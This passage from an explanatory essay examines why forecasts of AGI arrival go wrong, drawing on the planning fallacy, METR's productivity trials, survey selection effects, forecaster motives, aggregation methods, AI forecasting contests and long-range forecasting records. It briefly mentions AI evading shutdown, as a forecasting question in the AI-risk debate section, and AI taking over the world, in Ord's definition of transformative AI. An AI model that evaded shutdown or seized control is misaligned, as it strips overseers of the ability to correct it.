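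In a separate classroom survey, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects late. When Buehler and colleagues made people connect such experiences with their new prediction, the bias disappeared. In the last of the five studies, observers who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past record, but they expected the person to finish later than they actually did.

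Experts, too, can overlook how long similar projects took. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's story about his team, which was developing a school curriculum. Everyone, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After the team made its estimates, someone asked the expert how long comparable teams had taken. He said that some had never finished and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years.

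AI company leaders who forecast when their own company will build AGI are in the same position as the students and the curriculum team. But nobody can look up how long earlier superintelligence projects took, because none has succeeded. The closest substitute is the record of AI researchers, such as Simon in 1965, who promised human-level machines and missed their deadlines.

The planning fallacy should make people expect success too early, so it can't explain why so many forecasts of AI test scores were too low. But most survey respondents are not predicting their own projects. They are more like the observers in the last study, who were too pessimistic.

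Observers don't always correct an optimistic plan, though. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In each, a user asked about their own future, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events.

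The overestimate appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person with the goal never traded. In markets about outside events, other users quickly pushed prices down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they barely did so for personal goals. There, the correction came late and largely from the person with the goal, whose trades supplied 38% of the movement towards the outcome. The error was small, at 4.4 points, and going to the gym is very different from building superintelligence. But people who read a company's target date have the same problem as these traders, because they can see the goal but not the progress towards it.

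### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Insiders also have to judge how much AI is helping them now, because this affects how soon they expect AI to speed up research. METR tested this kind of judgement in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed each task in advance and estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

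The last column below applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken | One-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
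| Measured effect | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers had just done the work themselves, on code they knew well, but believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. They could predict how long each task would take fairly well, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The effect of AI is harder to judge because developers don't do the same task both with and without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

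METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The trial had only 16 developers, and METR's range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed up people working on small or unfamiliar ones. The trial measured how well people judged the tools of early 2025, not what AI tools do now.

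METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

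METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. Assessments therefore depend more on people's own estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

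Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. The respondents weren't necessarily wrong, because they were different people from the developers and were judging value instead of speed. But METR also checked seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the trial made them more realistic, though they may also have overcorrected.

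In the trial, the developers took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (1.19 divided by 0.80). If people who now report a threefold speed-up are wrong by the same factor, their true speed-up is about twofold. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, so a forecast that relies on how productive AI researchers feel could start from the wrong rate of progress.

### Who chooses the field

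People who work on AGI may expect it soon because of what they have learned, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon. Suppose 40 of 100 students think AGI will arrive before 2050 and 60 think it will come later. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second go into AGI research, the field gains 12 people who expect AGI before 2050 and 6 who don't. Two-thirds of the new researchers then expect AGI before 2050, compared with 40% of the students, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

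This may explain why people at the AGI conference gave a median date ten years earlier than the most-cited AI authors did, and why AGI researchers in Armstrong and Sotala's collection gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. But the most-cited authors and the other AI researchers had also chosen to work on AI, so a better comparison is with people who hadn't. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median date for AGI three years earlier than the experts' date. If choosing the field had made the experts' dates much too early, we would expect the superforecasters' date to be later. However, superforecasters also read what experts write, so the two groups' opinions aren't independent.

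Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.86, industry professionals 2.93 and academics 3.18. Hardly anyone who strongly agreed with that statement would choose a career in AI safety, so some of this difference must come from selection. Studying the risks may also make people more worried, and the survey can't separate the two effects. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research.

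### Who answers the survey

Surveys add another stage of selection, because most people who are invited don't respond. In 2023, AI Impacts sent its expert survey to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of recipients responded. The answers alone can't rule out a large bias. If 60% of respondents hold an opinion, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on what the nonrespondents think.

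Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they responded. They paid each respondent $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They then looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

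These gaps would matter if the missing groups expected different dates. For most characteristics, Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link with forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The exception was that respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others. Having too few of them would make the survey's date slightly too late. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so people with a special interest in the question did not dominate the survey.

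But checking jobs and citations can't detect people who decline because of their opinions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and refused to take part because many were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher believes. If many people refused for this reason, the survey lost some of its most sceptical respondents, and its forecast dates are too early.

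The number of people who could have followed Dietterich's example gives a rough limit on this effect. In 2023, 2,778 people responded to the survey and another 492 opened it but answered nothing. If all 492 refused because they thought HLMI would never arrive, including them would lower the combined chance of HLMI by 2047 from 50% to about 42%. That probably overstates the effect, since some of them must have been busy, but it leaves out people who recognised the survey from earlier years and never opened it.

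Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract more junior people as a result. Judging by the citation figures, she was probably right, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates people gave in the survey.

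### What people gain from early and late dates

A company leader who says that AGI is two years away gives investors a reason to pay more for the company's shares and engineers a reason to join. The Economist, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, suspected that some of the grandest claims about AI were made with "at least one eye on marketing". Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of forecasts on the LEAP panel anticipate much less progress than company leaders do when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

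A desire to sell is only one possible reason that leaders of AI companies predict AGI soon. They have seen unreleased models, and someone who thought AGI was fifty years away would be unlikely to found a company to build it. Power may also make people more optimistic about their plans. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who had been made to feel powerful were more likely to underestimate how long a task would take.

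*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) distinguishes people who honestly believe an unrealistic plan from those who know it is unrealistic. Honest optimism should remain when people have nothing to gain from it, as it did with the students' theses, but deliberate exaggeration should shrink when forecasts are anonymous and earn money only for accuracy. Comparing leaders' public dates with their anonymous ones would therefore show how much of their public optimism is deliberate exaggeration.

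It is plausible, though mostly speculation, that academics have reasons to prefer late dates. If AGI is far off, their skills will keep their value and they can worry less about what their research might lead to. Late dates are also more respectable in a field that lost much of its funding after the promises of the 1960s. By the time a fifty-year forecast fails, a professor will have retired and won't have to explain the mistake to colleagues, as they would after a failed five-year forecast. But if jobs strongly affected opinions, LEAP's industry professionals should also expect much faster progress than its other experts, and they don't.

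People who study AI risk have stakes too. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Some researchers told Scientific American that this funding might have influenced the survey's questions. Katja Grace replied that such criticism was "probably hard to head off", but said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe people out.

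### From a motive to an error

Both sides can point to the other's motives, so motives can't settle which side is right, but they do affect how much a statement is worth as evidence. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years and then hear a company leader say it will arrive by then. If the leader would say this whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 20%. If the leader is twice as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to 33%. People who treat a leader's early date as a reason to expect a later one lower their estimate below 20%, which neither case justifies.

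METR's trial offers a small test of whether stakes distort forecasts. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, which profit when people believe that AI makes programmers faster. The economics experts were mostly academics and PhD students. Both groups could earn money for accuracy. Their average forecasts were almost identical and wrong by nearly 60 percentage points, so the companies' interests probably didn't cause the error.

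The scored forecasts also don't support the idea that people without a stake judge better. Musk and Amodei had obvious reasons to give early dates, and several of their dates were too early. But on the 2022 tournament's AI questions, superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI to protect, gave the outcomes that occurred less than half the probability that the experts did.

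## What makes forecasts more reliable, and by how much

If neither researchers nor detached outsiders can be trusted to give the better date, one option is to combine their forecasts. People have also tried training forecasters, having them debate one another, and using AI to make the forecasts. Several of these methods measurably improve accuracy, but nearly all the measurements come from questions that resolved within a few years.

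### Combining forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions of the 2022 tournament (XPT) and found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to the 84th percentile, which is a large gain for the little work it takes to calculate a median.

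Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that differ between people, but not the errors they share. Suppose a group is typically three years off on a date because everyone has read the same misleading research, and each person also has an independent error of about four years. One forecaster is then typically √(3² + 4²) = 5 years off. Averaging 100 forecasters cuts the independent part to 0.4 years and the total to about 3. Adding another 10,000 people would barely help. The errors in XPT's AI forecasts look shared, since superforecasters and experts erred in the same direction.

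Averaging can also be too cautious. If five people each start at 50% and then see a different, independent clue that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, their average is 70%. Someone who had all five clues would multiply the odds and get about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, therefore pushed its averages away from 50%. If all five people saw the same clue, this adjustment makes the forecast overconfident. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and test results, so adjusting their average this way would be risky.

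The XPT crowd's forecasts were no more accurate than extending the current trend, and individuals' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. A careful forecaster gives each one 5%, and the no-change rule assigns each one 0%. There is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster on every question. If exactly one happens, the rule's Brier scores add up to 1 and the forecaster's to 0.95 (lower is better). The forecaster has better probabilities, but 20 questions are far too few to show it reliably.

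The no-change rule fails when something is improving quickly, as it did on the tournament's AI questions. The forecast that superintelligence won't arrive this year has been correct every year so far, and will be until the year it arrives. Extending a trend fails when the rate changes, and it requires past measurements, which don't exist for superintelligence.

### Widening the range

A forecaster who knows how often their ranges miss can calculate how much wider to make them. In a normal distribution, the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median, and the middle 50% extends 0.674. If someone's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide (1.645 / 0.674).

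A forecast might put AGI 4 to 16 years away. Widening that range by a factor of 2.44 around its midpoint of 10 gives a range from about 5 years ago to 25 years from now, which makes no sense. A logarithmic scale avoids this by working with ratios. The middle of the range is then 8 years, and the ends are half and double that. Widening the range by 2.44 changes the factor of 2 to 2^2.44, or about 5.4, so the new range runs from 8 / 5.4 to 8 × 5.4, or about 1.5 to 43 years. For a forecast made in December 2026, "late 2030 to late 2042" becomes "mid-2028 to 2070".

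The median stays at 8 years, but the chance of AGI within 5 years rises from 13% to 32%. The chance that it takes more than 25 years, Etzioni's cutoff, rises from 0.3% to 13%.

The figure of 2.4 is uncertain. If the forecaster had ten hits in 20 questions, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, and the right multiplier from about 1.5 to 4.6. A record on next year's test scores may also be a poor guide to errors in forecasts about 2045. But ranges that are wider than necessary spread probability over outcomes that the forecaster had good reason to rule out.

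In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for a wide range of dates without relying on a track record. He says well-informed people disagree so much about AI that anyone with a narrow range must think their peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly. He forecasts the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord had the same median in August 2026 but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

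### Training and feedback

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and included hundreds of questions, mostly about international politics. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results. The project gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training on probability, common biases and using the frequency of similar past events to make forecasts. The trained group was more accurate in all four years. Welton Chang and colleagues analysed the experiment and found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Part of the gain may have come from effort, because trained people also updated their forecasts more often.

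Working in teams helped more, making forecasts 23% more accurate on average than those of individuals. Differences in skill also lasted, and about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. Of the taught principles that trained forecasters noted using, only comparing the event with similar past events had a significant positive link with accuracy.

Forecasters of superintelligence can't easily learn this way. The project's volunteers could learn from hundreds of results in four years, while someone who makes their first 25-year forecast at 40 won't see the result until 65. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who are experts on forecasting tournaments, call them "misaligned" with forecasting existential risks, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the distant outcome are hard to find.

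It is also unclear which past events are similar to superintelligence. One person might compare it with earlier AI promises that failed, another with electricity, and a third with the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals. Each comparison suggests a different forecast, and a single outcome would not show which comparison was best.

Some of the skill is arithmetic, though, which needs no feedback. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes how people misjudge risk that builds up over time. An event with a 1% chance every year has a 63% chance of happening within a century, but someone who adds the yearly chances gets 100% and someone who averages them gets 1%.

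The same formula can check a forecast about AI. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years and the rate stays constant, it has a 41% chance of arriving within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Someone who forecasts 10% within five years and 15% within 25 implies that, if AGI doesn't arrive in the first five years, it has only about a 6% chance of arriving in the following 20. They may have a reason to expect such a slowdown, but they should be able to explain it.

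### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, where people could pool facts about events a few months away. It has achieved much less with AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, half of them worried about AI risk and half sceptical, what would change their estimates of it. The same people also spent eight weeks debating the risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

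| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times theirs at the end. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The institute had recruited people who disagreed strongly, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so a less divided group might have moved more.

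Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions, about AI evading shutdown, to close only about 5% of the gap.

The debate was more useful for showing where the two groups disagreed. They gave almost the same chance that "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, would arrive this century. But their forecasts of when AI would replace humans as the main influence on events differed by 405 years. People who seem to disagree about when AI will become capable may actually disagree about what happens afterwards.

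None of this shows whether anyone's forecast improved. Moving to 20% took the worried group slightly closer to the truth if the sceptics' initial forecast was right, but further from it if the true risk was 30%.

### AI forecasters

AI can now forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Some of the benchmark's questions ask how a data series, such as a share price, will move, and others come from prediction sites. AI matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the prediction-site questions.

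The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. It also points out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, which suggests that the model copied them. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

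A contest with fresh human forecasts had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI programs. The AI team was 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in the summer. The summer gap could easily be chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 AI programs finished 12 points behind, so adding weak forecasters to a crowd can make it much worse.

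These contests cover only near-term events. Metaculus scored the spring contest on 297 questions that all resolved between January and May. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists other abilities that researchers have yet to establish in AI. One is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how much more or less likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins an election. AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Another is separating causes from coincidences. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

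Forecasters are known to be weak at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. If AI forecasters make the same mistakes about AI as people do, averaging human and AI forecasts will not remove those mistakes.

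AI greatly reduces the human effort needed for thorough forecasting. A question with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations. An AI system can work through each one, which no human team would want to do. Checking them all could expose contradictions in a long-range forecast, though a consistent forecast can still be wrong by decades.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser found little usable evidence of how accurate people's forecasts are over ten years or more, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Most of the old forecasts he examined were too vague to score or had no probability attached. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 can't be scored without deciding whether a chess computer counts. Few of the forecasts could be compared with a simple rule to show how hard the question was.

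Even precise forecasts were hard to score. A study he commissioned marked one as wrong by 13 years because the predicted arrangement of space antennas already existed when the forecast was made. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, but this one described what would be true in 1985.

Tetlock's older study of political experts has better data, and it shows a smaller decline in accuracy at longer ranges than people often assume. The typical gap between the experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years and 16 for longer ones, mostly of three to five years. The experts also became somewhat worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Tetlock once wrote that accuracy declined "toward chance" five years out, which suggests a larger drop than these results show.

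A few of Tetlock's questions covered the next 25 years, and he and his colleagues scored them in 2022. Forecasters had estimated in 1988 and 1997 which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and in 1997 they also estimated which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

So expertise can still help after 25 years, at least on some questions. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes. Someone who knew in 1997 which countries had reactors and hostile neighbours knew much of what mattered for the next 25 years, whereas an AI researcher in 1997 did not know which methods the field would be using in 2022. The samples were also small, and the forecasters had little time to think.

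There are no long-range results yet to show whose forecasts to trust, and short-range results don't help much. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between people's accuracy on XPT's resolved questions and their views of long-run risk.

This means that picking the most accurate people leaves about the same spread of opinion about the rest of the century. It doesn't prove that good short-range forecasters are bad at long-range forecasting. The 38 questions may also be a poor test of judgement about AI, since only a few were about it. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

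### Planning without a reliable date

Even if nobody can narrow the range of possible dates much, people can still choose plans that work across most of it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build the expertise to evaluate AI systems and track their abilities, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend more on the date, such as imposing strict safety requirements soon, which makes most sense if transformative AI arrives early, or waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes most sense if it arrives late.

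Widening a forecast can change a decision even if the median stays the same. Suppose a government can prepare now or wait five years, and preparing now would prevent all the losses it would suffer if AGI arrived before it was ready. Under the 4-to-16-year range, there is a 13% chance that AGI arrives during the wait, so preparing now is worthwhile if those losses would be at least eight times the cost of starting early. Under the widened range, the chance is 32%, so preparing now is worthwhile if the losses would be at least three times that cost.

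But preparing too early can do harm beyond the money spent. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation could favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers and restrict defensive uses of AI. It could also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never pursued. They add that the argument that being unprepared is worse can, if taken to extremes, justify almost any spending on precautions.

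Planning only for an early date also rules out slow projects that might be worth doing. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing on it too heavily. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* replied that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early.

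Plans can also specify when to reconsider them. One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They don't want an automatic response, because AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable without policy changing much. This trigger may be close. If the longest tasks AI can now usually finish would take a person about a week, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month in the summer of 2027. Training a government's evaluators would probably take longer than that.
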